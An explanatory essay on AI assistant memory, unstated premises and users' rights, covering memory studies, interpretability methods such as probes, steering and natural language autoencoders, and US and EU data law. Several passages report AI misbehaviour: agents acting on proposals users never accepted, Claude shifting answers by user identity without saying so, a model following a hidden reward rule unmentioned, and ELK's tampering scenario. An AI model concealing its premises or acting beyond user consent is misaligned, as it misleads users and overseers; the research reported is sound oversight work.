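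Other assistants offer different controls. Jarin and colleagues tested free accounts in June and July 2026 and found that Claude's settings let users delete memory entries, while Copilot's had a button to delete them all. Google's documentation described a similar option for Gemini, but the option didn't appear in the test accounts, so the researchers deleted the whole activity history. All three products turn memory on by default, as do ChatGPT and the companion app Replika.

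The move from lists to summaries has made an assistant's memory harder for users to check in one respect. Users can check a list of saved memories one claim at a time. A summary is quicker to read, but OpenAI states that it leaves out some details, including some from sources it doesn't display individually. If "goes home midweek" is one of those details, Keller can read the whole summary and find nothing wrong.

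### What ChatGPT saved about its users

Users have a reason to check what an assistant has stored, because they request very few of the entries themselves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT records of 80 people, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it for research. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". They found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4 per cent, and ChatGPT had started the rest itself.

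Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same figure from a larger and different group. They examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classified 95.36 per cent as started by the system. They searched for request phrases in several languages and allowed for spelling mistakes. Both studies would miss requests in unusual words, but only a great many of those would change the conclusion. Both also cover the older saved memories. With background synthesis, users have even less reason to know that ChatGPT has recorded something.

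Notices don't fully solve this. In their own tests, Zaman and Hoque found that the "memory updated" message didn't appear every time ChatGPT saved something.

Dash and colleagues classified 52 per cent of the entries as containing psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. The category also includes preferences and goals, which appeared in almost three quarters of the psychological entries, so the figure doesn't measure how many entries were intimate. About 28 per cent of all entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7 per cent contained data in its specially protected categories, most often about health.

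Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said, but this figure measures word overlap. On average, 84 per cent of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's earlier messages or in memories that ChatGPT had already stored. The overlap was 47 per cent when entries were compared with only the latest message. An entry can reuse the user's words and still be wrong, and one that repeats an earlier false memory would score well.

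In a second test, which comes closer to measuring accuracy, the researchers asked a language model to judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were probably unfair, because the model couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Even so, the last two groups make up about 185 of the 2,050 entries, and a false entry can do harm each time an agent uses it.

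### How false entries arise

Some errors begin with a small guess. In the study by Dash and colleagues, one user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana," though the user may have been choosing music for someone else. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT also recorded passing symptoms as lasting traits, so a question about a cough could be saved as a note about a persistent cough.

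An assistant can also mistake its own suggestion for the user's decision. Chen and colleagues give the example of an assistant that offers to decline all future cold sales pitches without asking. In one version the user agrees, and in another she changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask her in the second, but if its memory contains only "decline sales pitches", it can't tell whether she agreed.

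The researchers built 160 scenarios around standing arrangements of this kind and tested four models with six memory set-ups. They counted a pair as correct only if the agent acted on the accepted proposal and asked about the ignored one. No combination of model and set-up got more than 23 per cent of pairs right. When the models were given the full conversation history instead of extracted memories, they still got at most 14 per cent right. The history contained the evidence that the user hadn't agreed, but the models often failed to act on it.

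The error was visible in the stored records of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. They recorded 86 to 100 per cent of the ignored proposals they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user. With one underlying model, turning memory on increased the rate of acting on ignored proposals by 14 percentage points for Hermes and 11 for OpenJarvis.

In Lewis's account of conversation, people come to take a new assumption for granted if nobody objects. This rule works poorly for an assistant's proposals, because users ignore many of them. Chen and colleagues found that 24.3 per cent of assistant proposals in a large collection of real chats got no response.

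Better records of where an arrangement came from reduce this error. The researchers added a ledger that recorded who had proposed each arrangement, whether the user had accepted it, and where it applied, and the software checked this ledger before consequential actions. With one memory system, this reduced unauthorised actions from 44 to 8 per cent for a Qwen model and from 30 to 9 per cent for a DeepSeek model. A memory page could show users the same information. They would react very differently to "You asked me to decline sales pitches" than to "I suggested declining sales pitches, and you didn't reply".

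False entries can come from true facts. Suppose a user mentions in March that she has a new job and in May that she has moved to Boston. An assistant might save "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", which gets both facts right but the reason wrong, since she moved to be near her mother. Liu and Zhao use the same kind of sentence to explain why checking individual facts isn't enough. Other entries record a plan as something that has already happened.

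OpenAI's background process could make this last mistake. In the company's example, a note records that the user is going to Singapore, and once the date has passed, the process rewrites it to record that she went. This keeps the memory current if she took the trip, but if she cancelled without telling ChatGPT, the new note would be false and would have overwritten an accurate record of her plan.

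Liu and Zhao checked 400 memories that two memory systems had written from long conversation records, to estimate how common unsupported memories are. They first compared each memory with the passages the system had cited for it, then searched more widely in the earlier conversation. Of the memories that the cited passages didn't support, nearly 60 per cent had support elsewhere. After the wider search, between 17 and 21 per cent of all the memories still lacked support. That is about twice the share of doubtful entries in ChatGPT, but the studies covered different systems, and Liu and Zhao required evidence for every part of a memory.

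When the researchers asked language models to screen new memories, the models let through between 59 and 89 per cent of the unsupported ones. This is perhaps the best evidence for involving the user. The woman who moved to Boston knows why she moved, so she could spot the error by reading the entry, without any citations. The same study also gives a reason not to rely on provenance alone, because a user who sees only an incomplete citation might delete a true memory.

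### Facts that the memory page doesn't show

Users can correct only the memory entries they can see. To test how much users can see, Jarin and colleagues invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes, from diet to immigration status. They gave most attributes unusual values, so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. They mentioned these facts to five assistants during ordinary tasks, such as writing an email, without asking them to remember anything.

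Afterwards they deleted the chats but kept the assistants' memories. They looked at each memory page and asked about every attribute: "Do you remember my <attribute>? If yes, tell me exactly." Finally they deleted the memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Assistant | Attributes on the memory page (of 83) | Attributes recovered by direct questions (of 83) | Answers that gave the fact after chats were deleted | Answers that gave the fact after memories were deleted too |
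|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 59 | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 32 | 40 | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 21 | 21 | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Copilot | 0 | 29 | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 0 | 25 | 10.3% | 0.0% |

The first two columns count attributes that appeared at least once, while the percentages are averages over all answers to direct questions.

Across the five assistants, the memory pages showed a total of 86 attributes, while direct questions recovered 174, about twice as many. On average, the questions recovered between 17 and 18 more of the 83 attributes per assistant, a difference of 21.2 percentage points. Jarin and colleagues summarise this as visible memory revealing about 20 per cent less than the assistants store, but that figure is in percentage points of the 83 attributes, not a percentage of what was stored.

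The gap is avoidable, since Claude's page displayed as many attributes as direct questions recovered, though not exactly the same ones. Copilot's page was empty after the ordinary conversations, but showed 33 attributes when the researchers had pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this". Direct questions then recovered about 48, so the page showed only part of what Copilot had stored after a cue, and none of what it had stored without one, which users are least likely to know about.

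The deletion results are worrying but harder to interpret. ChatGPT still gave the planted fact in more than a quarter of answers after the researchers had deleted everything they could. The surviving details included a medical condition and a break with the person's parents. Copilot's results barely changed after the researchers deleted its memories, but in the version with pasted text they fell from 33.3 to 1.9 per cent. A difference that large suggests that timing or some other detail of the procedure strongly affects the results.

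The 48-hour wait is one possible explanation. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and when a user turns off ChatGPT's use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from them for deletion within 30 days. The test therefore can't distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion. The study also used only two invented people and free accounts, and OpenAI planned to move free users to its rebuilt memory around the same time. Slow deletion can still harm a user. If Keller deletes the note about midweek returns on Monday and her agent acts on it on Wednesday, she still loses the room.

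### Sensitive details and long lists

A complete memory page would gather private details from hundreds of chats in one place, where anyone with access could read them in a minute. Zaman and Hoque warn that health details could be exposed on a shared family device or in a hijacked account. Some people might prefer a page that leaves out a miscarriage or a debt.

But leaving a detail off the page doesn't make it inaccessible. Anyone with access to Jarin and colleagues' test accounts could have recovered the hidden attributes by asking for them. The researchers also got Gemini to send emails that disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, although nobody had mentioned them in the conversation that produced the email. Hiding such entries mainly prevents the user from finding and deleting them. Jarin and colleagues suggest leaving ordinary preferences open to view and requiring a password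 or PIN for sensitive categories. That would protect a user from a curious relative while still letting her see her own records.

The assistant could also store less. Dash and colleagues trained models to rephrase a user's question before she sends it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94 per cent of the rephrased questions no longer linked the sensitive detail to the user. The assistant can't later rely wrongly on a detail it never stored, but it also loses information that might have improved its advice.

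Summaries pose a different problem, because making them more complete makes them harder to read. Few people will read a thousand entries, so a false one may go unnoticed in a full list just as it would if a summary left it out. OpenAI says users can read the highlights and ask ChatGPT about anything they want to explore further. This works for users who already suspect an error, but others will ask a general question. In Jarin and colleagues' tests, "What do you remember about me?" recovered only 26 attributes from ChatGPT, fewer than its memory page showed and less than half of what specific questions recovered.

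A better solution is to keep the full list searchable and show the relevant entries when an agent is about to use them. When Keller's agent plans her trip to Oslo, it should tell her "I'm assuming you'll leave on Wednesday, because my notes say you usually go home midweek", with a button that corrects both the note and the booking. This combines an open memory with the practice of stating premises, and Keller doesn't have to open the settings or review what the agent has stored about her diet and taste in films.

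Even with an open memory, people couldn't correct some of the premises an agent acts on. It wouldn't help Thomas Reed, because he isn't a user of the landlord's agent. A generalisation about work trips that the model learned in training wouldn't appear in the memory either, so Keller could delete every stored memory and her agent might still cancel her Thursday night.

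## The view that beliefs should be read from the model itself

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports signs in the model's internal activity that it was treating one such user as a Russian writing in a second language. The user had mentioned vodka, but the signs appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found faulty training data that would explain the behaviour, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

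The user could have corrected this premise in a few words, but no message, file or memory entry contained it. Ruth Keller would have the same problem if her agent had picked up a rule that work trips end on Wednesday. People who hold this view argue that developers should use *belief elicitation* to find such premises. This is any method of finding out what a model takes to be true, whether by asking it or by examining its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes.

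Reading a model's written reasoning often isn't enough to find the beliefs it acts on. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude tasks in which the user's identity should have made no difference, and varied the name and email address it could see. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's stated confidence that it would do what it had just promised fell by 5 percentage points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The average effects for prominent people in AI were much smaller, at 1.4 points for confidence. Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84 per cent), although the researchers could see only summaries of that reasoning. The user could have opened the file that contained the name, but she would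 have had no way to tell that the name was affecting the answers.

### Latent knowledge and contrast-consistent search

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the research problem its name. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show if someone carries out a plan. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever has happened. The model may contain the information that a camera has been tampered with, and the problem is to train it to report this. Rewarding answers that people judge correct doesn't solve the problem, because the model could learn to give whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

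In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, which requires nobody to judge which statements are true. It turns each question into a pair, such as "Keller flies home on Wednesday" and "Keller does not fly home on Wednesday", and records the model's activations for both. A small classifier then gives each statement a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the claim and *p*⁻ for its negation. Training adjusts the classifier to make this loss as small as possible:

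(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second is small when either probability is near zero, which stops the classifier from outputting one half for every input.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

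The formula rewards consistency and confidence, which a classifier can achieve without tracking truth. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a classifier can reach a loss of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, it could give the claim a probability of 1 and its negation 0 whenever the question mentions a hotel, and do the reverse whenever it doesn't. Every pair then sums to one, and every answer is confident. In their experiments, the classifier often learned to detect irrelevant words they had added to the text, and when the text included a character's opinion, it could learn the opinion. In Keller's case, such a classifier might report the claim in the airline's old email instead of what the agent was relying on.

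### Asking the model for its assumptions

Asking a model what it believes is still the most common approach, according to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the research group EleutherAI. It takes little effort and works even when researchers cannot inspect the model's internals. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models about their assumptions in a structured form. They were studying social sycophancy, the tendency of models to affirm users too readily, for instance by telling them they did nothing wrong. They suspected that models do this because they overestimate how often users want reassurance.

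Their open-ended prompt tells a model to infer its three most likely "mental models" of the user, each with a name, a description and a probability, and then to write its reply. One user admitted to parking in spaces reserved for groups such as expectant mothers and asked whether this was wrong. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 that the user was annoyed at the reserved spaces, 0.3 that they wanted justification and 0.2 that they were rebelling against social rules. In the scored version, the model instead rates nine fixed dimensions from 0 to 1 and explains its ratings. These dimensions include whether the user wants validation, wants emotional support, is in the right, or has more information about the situation than the model.

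The researchers collected open-ended assumptions for 500 prompts from each of six datasets. In the three datasets of personal advice and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase, appearing in 12 to 16 per cent of responses on average. For posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, it appeared in 28 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs and 27 per cent of Gemini's. In a dataset of ordinary chats, the most frequent phrases were mostly about creative writing.

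Human raters found the assumptions plausible. For 90 prompts, the researchers had each model list its ten most likely descriptions of the user and showed raters the first, fifth and tenth. Raters chose the best of the three and scored its accuracy from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.3 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for Gemini and Llama-70B. Raters chose the model's first description more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The models' numerical scores agreed moderately with human judgement. For the largest models, if raters saw a trait in one prompt and not in another, the model scored the first prompt higher about 72 per cent of the time.

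These ratings come from strangers reading the same message, so they can't establish what the user wanted. To get closer to that, Cheng and colleagues compared what people expect from an AI with what they expect from a person. For questions that implicitly sought validation, 94 per cent of answers in the human condition named emotional support or reassurance, against 58 per cent in the AI condition. For the forum posts, the figures were 68 and 54 per cent. However, the two groups answered slightly different questions, as one judged what the asker was seeking and the other imagined asking an AI themselves. When a further test matched the wording more closely, people still expected more information and practical help from an AI than from a person. More than half of the answers about AI still named comfort or reassurance, so a model that assumes the user wants validation will often be right,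 but it needs a way to find out when it is wrong.

Asking a model to score its assumptions before replying also sometimes made its replies more sycophantic. A product that asks its model to list assumptions for the user could therefore change the behaviour the list is meant to expose. Asking in a separate copy of the conversation could avoid this, but the assumptions listed there might not be the ones that influenced the reply.

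### Training a probe and steering with it

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *v* · *h* + *b*

Here *v* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. To train a probe for "wants emotional support", researchers run many prompts with known scores through the model, record the activations, and adjust the weights until the formula reproduces the scores. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes, a technique called *steering*, should make it behave as though the user wanted more support, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

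Cheng and colleagues trained 63 probes in this way, using about 10,000 prompts and the scores that models had given when prompted for them. On average, the probes explained 64 per cent of the variation in the scores for Llama-70B and 50 per cent for the smaller Llama-8B. For emotional support, the figure reached 91 per cent on Llama-70B. However, many of the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini, while the activations came from Llama. A probe trained on this mix may partly predict GPT-4o's answers about the user instead of Llama's assumptions.

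The steering test is better evidence that the probes found something Llama uses. The researchers tried nine strengths, from −4 to 4, and had a language model rate the replies for three kinds of sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5. Six assumptions, such as that the user wants validation or is in the right, should have increased sycophancy. Turning them up made replies more indirect and more emotionally validating. For validation, the rank correlation was above 0.89 for all but three probes. A value of 1 would mean that the rating rose at every step, but rank correlations measure only how consistently the replies changed, so a high value can accompany a small change. Turning up the assumptions that the user wants information or practical help reduced validation, with correlations below −0.79 for every probe, and made Llama slightly less likely to accept the user's framing of the situation.

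The researchers expected one dimension, the assumption that the user wants objectivity, to reduce sycophancy, but turning it up made replies more indirect. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity gives more opinionated answers, which are also more direct. If users had this control, someone tired of vague answers might turn "wants objectivity" up and get vaguer ones.

Steering by assumptions lowered a standard measure of response quality by at most about 10 per cent within the tested range. Steering with probes trained directly on sycophancy ratings reduced sycophancy by a similar amount, but lowered quality by more than half in the worst case. Steering by assumptions only weakly affected factual errors and answers to questions that contained myths about cancer, perhaps because changing what a model assumes about a user can't supply medical knowledge it lacks.

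*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own answers as the target throughout. After a conversation, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as continent, gender and education, and shuffled the options to cancel any preference for a particular letter. They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and added these to the activations of a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. Training adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first.

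People can read and change those 128 numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B, editing them changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute to the intended value in 78 per cent of tests, compared with 21 per cent for steering on the raw activations and 13 per cent for random changes. In the team's illustration, changing a user's assumed income from middle to low produces cheaper travel suggestions. But answers about the other 12 attributes also changed in 37 per cent of cases, so a user who corrected the model's assumption about her income might unknowingly change its assumptions about her education or politics too.

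The same study found that probes trained on artificial examples work poorly on natural conversations. Researchers often create these examples by stating the attribute outright or adding a stereotypical cue to the prompt. Probes trained this way scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what the models inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72 on the same inferences. A developer who tests a probe only on artificial prompts could therefore think it is almost perfect when it fails on most real users.

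### Training a model to describe activations in words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. More recent methods train a language model to take activations as input and describe them in ordinary sentences. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained such a decoder to answer questions about the user. They started from what they call a *revealed belief*, one that shows in how a model answers a related request. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that answers in euros has revealed a belief about where she is from.

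The team built up to 109,000 training examples in which a model's answers consistently revealed a particular attribute. They then tested the decoder on real conversations with people who had stated their gender in a survey. It gave the right gender for 61 per cent, only five points above the 56 per cent the team got by asking the model to guess. It agreed with the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, which is the more relevant figure because a decoder should report the model's mistakes about the user as well as its correct guesses. But it still misreported the model's belief in more than a quarter of cases. The test on real conversations used one small model and covered only gender, because the team couldn't find neutral questions that would reveal other attributes.

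*Activation Oracles* (2025) extended the approach to questions about anything a model's activations might contain. In one test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle had to name the word from the activations. Oracles could recover such information even though they had never been trained on activations from models altered in this way. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on activations from altered models can leave an oracle unable to detect the concept it should reveal. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence doesn't reflect the uncertainty in its own activations, so a user would learn little from seeing "I'm 95 per cent sure" beside a premise.

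These decoders learn from examples with known answers, which are hard to obtain for what goes on inside a model. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the Russian replies avoid this by checking each description against the activation itself. They work in four steps:

1. The researchers take an activation from the model they want to study.
2. A second model, the *verbaliser*, reads the activation and writes a description of it.
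3. A third model, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it closer.

A description that omits important information makes the reconstruction worse. In principle, the two models could develop a private code, so the researchers first train both on ordinary text summaries. A penalty for straying from that initial style, also described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), helps keep the text readable. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in their ordinary meaning. The finished systems could account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

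People can also edit the descriptions. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. Editing the plain-language description had changed a premise that the model hadn't stated. In another test, the team tried to replace a planned rhyme about a rabbit with one about a mouse, and the edit worked only about half the time.

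The main weakness of these descriptions is that they contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such errors were common and didn't become rarer with training. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. Factual premises are often specific, so these descriptions are poorly suited to showing them. A description of Keller's agent might correctly mention a business trip but invent the day of the flight. Developers can use such descriptions as leads to check, as Anthropic's team did when it looked for the faulty training data, but Keller would need something more reliable before she changed a booking.

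A model might also describe its own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes tests in which researchers inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into a model and asked what it noticed. Models could sometimes detect the insertion and name the concept. If this became reliable, an agent could report its unstated premises in its request for approval. Because models currently succeed only sometimes, the user can't tell a real report from an invented one.

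### Dashboards that show users how a model sees them

In 2024, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues built a dashboard that used probes to show ordinary users what a chatbot's activations indicated about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot ran on Llama 2, an open model. The dashboard appeared beside the chat and updated as the conversation went on. Users could change an attribute if it was wrong or if they were curious, and the software steered the model accordingly.

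Nineteen people tried the dashboard in a study. They liked seeing the model's picture of them and felt more in control. They also used the controls to compare answers to different presumed users, which exposed biased behaviour. A user who changes "low status" to "high status" and gets better advice learns how the presumption was affecting her, which she can't learn from a memory page. The study was small, though, and a feeling of control is weaker evidence than a count of errors that people noticed and fixed.

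Later work casts doubt on the probes behind such displays. Holmov and colleagues list the 2024 dashboard among the projects that relied on artificial cues, and warn that such methods may not carry over to real conversations, although they didn't test the dashboard itself. They also found that their three models represented the user by default as male, European and middle-income, though with low confidence for most of these attributes. A low-income woman in Lagos would therefore have more to correct than people who fit the default, and would benefit more from a working display.

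Showing people a model's internals doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested an interface that showed people designing their own chatbots the personality inferred from the model's activations. The 80 participants sent an average of 8.2 messages with the display and 9.1 without it, and wrote an average of 1.64 and 1.58 versions of their chatbot's instructions, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. People may respond more strongly to a false claim about themselves than to a chart of a chatbot's character, but this needs testing. Cheng and colleagues propose a dashboard of assumptions that users could adjust during a conversation, but say that how people would respond is an open question.

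### Rare traits, missing categories and closed models

Even an accurate probe can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a dashboard includes a probe for whether a user is over 75, and the probe is right for 90 per cent of people in each age group. Five per cent of users are over 75. Out of 1,000 users, 50 are over 75, and the probe flags 45 of them. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 950, which is 95 people. So 140 users see the label "over 75", and it is true of only 45:

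45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32

About two thirds of the labels are false. A probe that never flagged anybody would be 95 per cent accurate, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a probe detects rare traits. If the probe were right for 99 per cent of each group, about 84 per cent of the labels would be true.

A false label can have two causes, which the user can't tell apart from the screen. The model may presume that a 40-year-old user is over 75, in which case her correction is useful. Or the model may have her age right while the probe misreads it. She then corrects a premise that the model never held, and the steering may disturb something else. Even when a probe reads an activation correctly, the model may not use the information when it acts. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* that decoding shows only that the information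 is available.

Probes also miss whatever nobody thought to look for. The 13 attributes in the study by Holmov and colleagues don't include "goes home midweek" or "lost an eviction case". Asking open questions and describing activations in words can reveal premises that nobody anticipated, but the results are harder to verify.

Probes, decoders and autoencoders all need access to the model's activations. The company that runs a closed model has this access, but Keller and a landlord who rents a screening product don't. Keller depends on the developer to build the display and keep it accurate after each new version. The developer can also use the same tools without involving her. When Anthropic's researchers traced the Russian replies to bad training data, they found an error that could be fixed once for everyone, including users who would never have opened a dashboard.

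Thomas Reed would gain little from any of this, because he never talks to the landlord's agent and would have no dashboard to look at. The developer might find from the agent's activations that it has confused him with the evicted man of the same name, but the landlord's screening report already contains that mistake. Holmov and colleagues also warn that nobody should use what they extract to make decisions about individuals. If a landlord bought an estimate of an applicant's income produced by a probe, the landlord would have one more claim about the applicant that the applicant couldn't see.

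## The view that people need a legal right to see and correct the data

An open memory or a dashboard helps the person who uses an agent, but Thomas Reed, who lost a flat over another man's eviction judgment, had never used the landlord's agent. The screening company earns its money from landlords, so it has little commercial reason to show applicants anything. Landlords have little reason either, because a landlord with forty applicants for one flat loses almost nothing by mistakenly refusing a good tenant but may lose months of rent by accepting a bad one.

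People who hold this view conclude that the person who can correct the data will see it only if there is a legal duty to show it to them. The duty usually applies after an *adverse decision*, which denies a person something, such as a loan, job or tenancy, or gives them worse terms. Lawyers call correcting inaccurate personal data *rectification*.

### Where these rights came from

In 1970, US credit bureaus held files on millions of Americans, who generally had no right to see them. Some investigators filled their reports with neighbours' opinions of a person's character. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act that year, which gave people a way to learn what their files contained and to dispute it.

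Three years later, a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set out the general idea in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973). It proposed a code of fair information practices with five principles:

- No organisation should keep personal records in a system whose existence is secret.
- People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it.
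- People should be able to stop an organisation from using their information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People should be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- Organisations should make sure that data are reliable enough for the intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

Congress applied much of this code to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974, and the code also influenced later data protection laws in many countries. Reed's case shows why the committee asked for more than a right to correct records. He has to know that somebody consulted a record before he can ask to see it, and he has to see it before he can correct it.

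### Reed's refusal under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Assume that the landlord bought the eviction search from a screening company. That company is then probably a *consumer reporting agency*, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply reports on them to others. What it sold is a *consumer report*, because it bears on Reed's character or reputation and helps someone decide whether he can have a tenancy. The Act also covers reports for credit, insurance and employment. Reed's case would go through five steps:

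1. **Notice.** The landlord must tell Reed that a report contributed to the refusal and name the company that supplied it. The notice must also tell him that he can dispute the report and get a free copy of his file if he asks within 60 days.
2. **The file.** Reed proves his identity to the screening company, which must disclose the information in his file, where it came from and who recently obtained a report on him. He sees the eviction judgment.
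3. **The dispute.** He tells the company that the judgment is against another man, and encloses proof of his date of birth and past addresses.
4. **Reinvestigation.** The company must investigate free of charge within 30 days. It can take up to 15 days more if Reed sends further relevant information during that time.
5. **The result.** If the company finds the entry inaccurate or can't verify it, it must correct or delete the entry. If it keeps the entry, Reed can add a brief statement of dispute, which the company must include or summarise in later reports.

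The two-line message that Reed received would break the law at step 1 because it didn't mention a report. But even a lawful notice doesn't have to mention the eviction. It has to name the source of the report, and Reed has to ask that source for the contents.

Under step 5, Reed doesn't have to prove that he was never evicted. If the company matched him to the judgment by name and county and can't find a birth date or address that links him to it, it has to delete the entry as unverified.

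However, the company whose report a person disputes also judges the dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, has accused one credit reporting agency of doing little more than sending an automated form to whoever supplied the data and adopting the reply. A court dismissed the claim that this was an unfair practice, because the regulator hadn't shown enough injury, but let claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act proceed, including failures to investigate and to delete unverified information, Orrick (2025) reports. In October 2025, the court also allowed amended versions of claims it had earlier dismissed as too late, according to Orrick's *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025).

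Reed can also sue. If the company broke the Act wilfully, a court can award him between $100 and $1,000 without proof of financial loss, as well as punitive damages and his lawyer's fees. Lawyers can combine many small claims into a class action, which gives screening companies a financial reason to care about people who aren't their customers.

A real case closely resembles Reed's. In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez after a credit report from TransUnion flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent him a copy without the alert and told him about the alert in a separate letter. He sued for himself and 8,184 other people, and a jury found that TransUnion had failed to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy.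 In 2021, the US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose alerts had gone to businesses could pursue that claim in federal court. The Court held that the others, whose files also contained false alerts, had not yet suffered a concrete harm because nobody else had seen the alerts.

The Act's main weakness for Reed is its timing. If he requests his file at once, disputes the entry a week later and gets an answer after 30 days, more than five weeks will have passed since the refusal. By then the landlord has let the flat to someone else. The correction may help him get the next flat, but the Act doesn't require the landlord to reconsider the first application.

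A second weakness is that the procedure depends on a separate company gathering the records. Few landlords would search court files themselves, but an agent can do it in seconds. If the landlord's own agent looks Reed up on the court's public website, there may be no consumer reporting agency and so no consumer report. Reed would then have no right under the Act to a notice, a file or an investigation, even though the mistake and the refusal would be the same.

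### Showing the report before the decision

The Act has a stricter rule for employment, which Congress added in 1996. An employer who intends to reject an applicant because of a consumer report must first give them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. The Act doesn't set how long the employer must then wait, but many allow about five business days.

If Reed had applied to be the building's caretaker, the employer would have had to show him the eviction judgment while the job was still open. He could have replied the same day that he was a different Thomas Reed. The employer could still have rejected him, because the Act doesn't require it to keep the job open during a reinvestigation.

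Under the employment rule, the affected person must be shown the claim in time to object. The look-or-ask standard for agents requires a timely chance to object only for the user.

Congress could extend the rule to housing, though landlords would object to the delay. At a rent of $1,800 a month, holding a flat empty for five days costs $300. A few days' wait made sense when employers sent reports by post, but an agent can send Reed the record within a minute of finding it and ask whether it is about him. If he has one day to answer, the delay costs at most $60, and nothing if the flat isn't vacant yet.

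### Access, correction and explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers most organisations that handle personal data, whether or not a reporting agency is involved. That includes a landlord whose agent searches the court records directly. If Reed had applied for a flat in the EU, the landlord would normally have had to tell him within a month that it had obtained data about him from another source, and what that source was.

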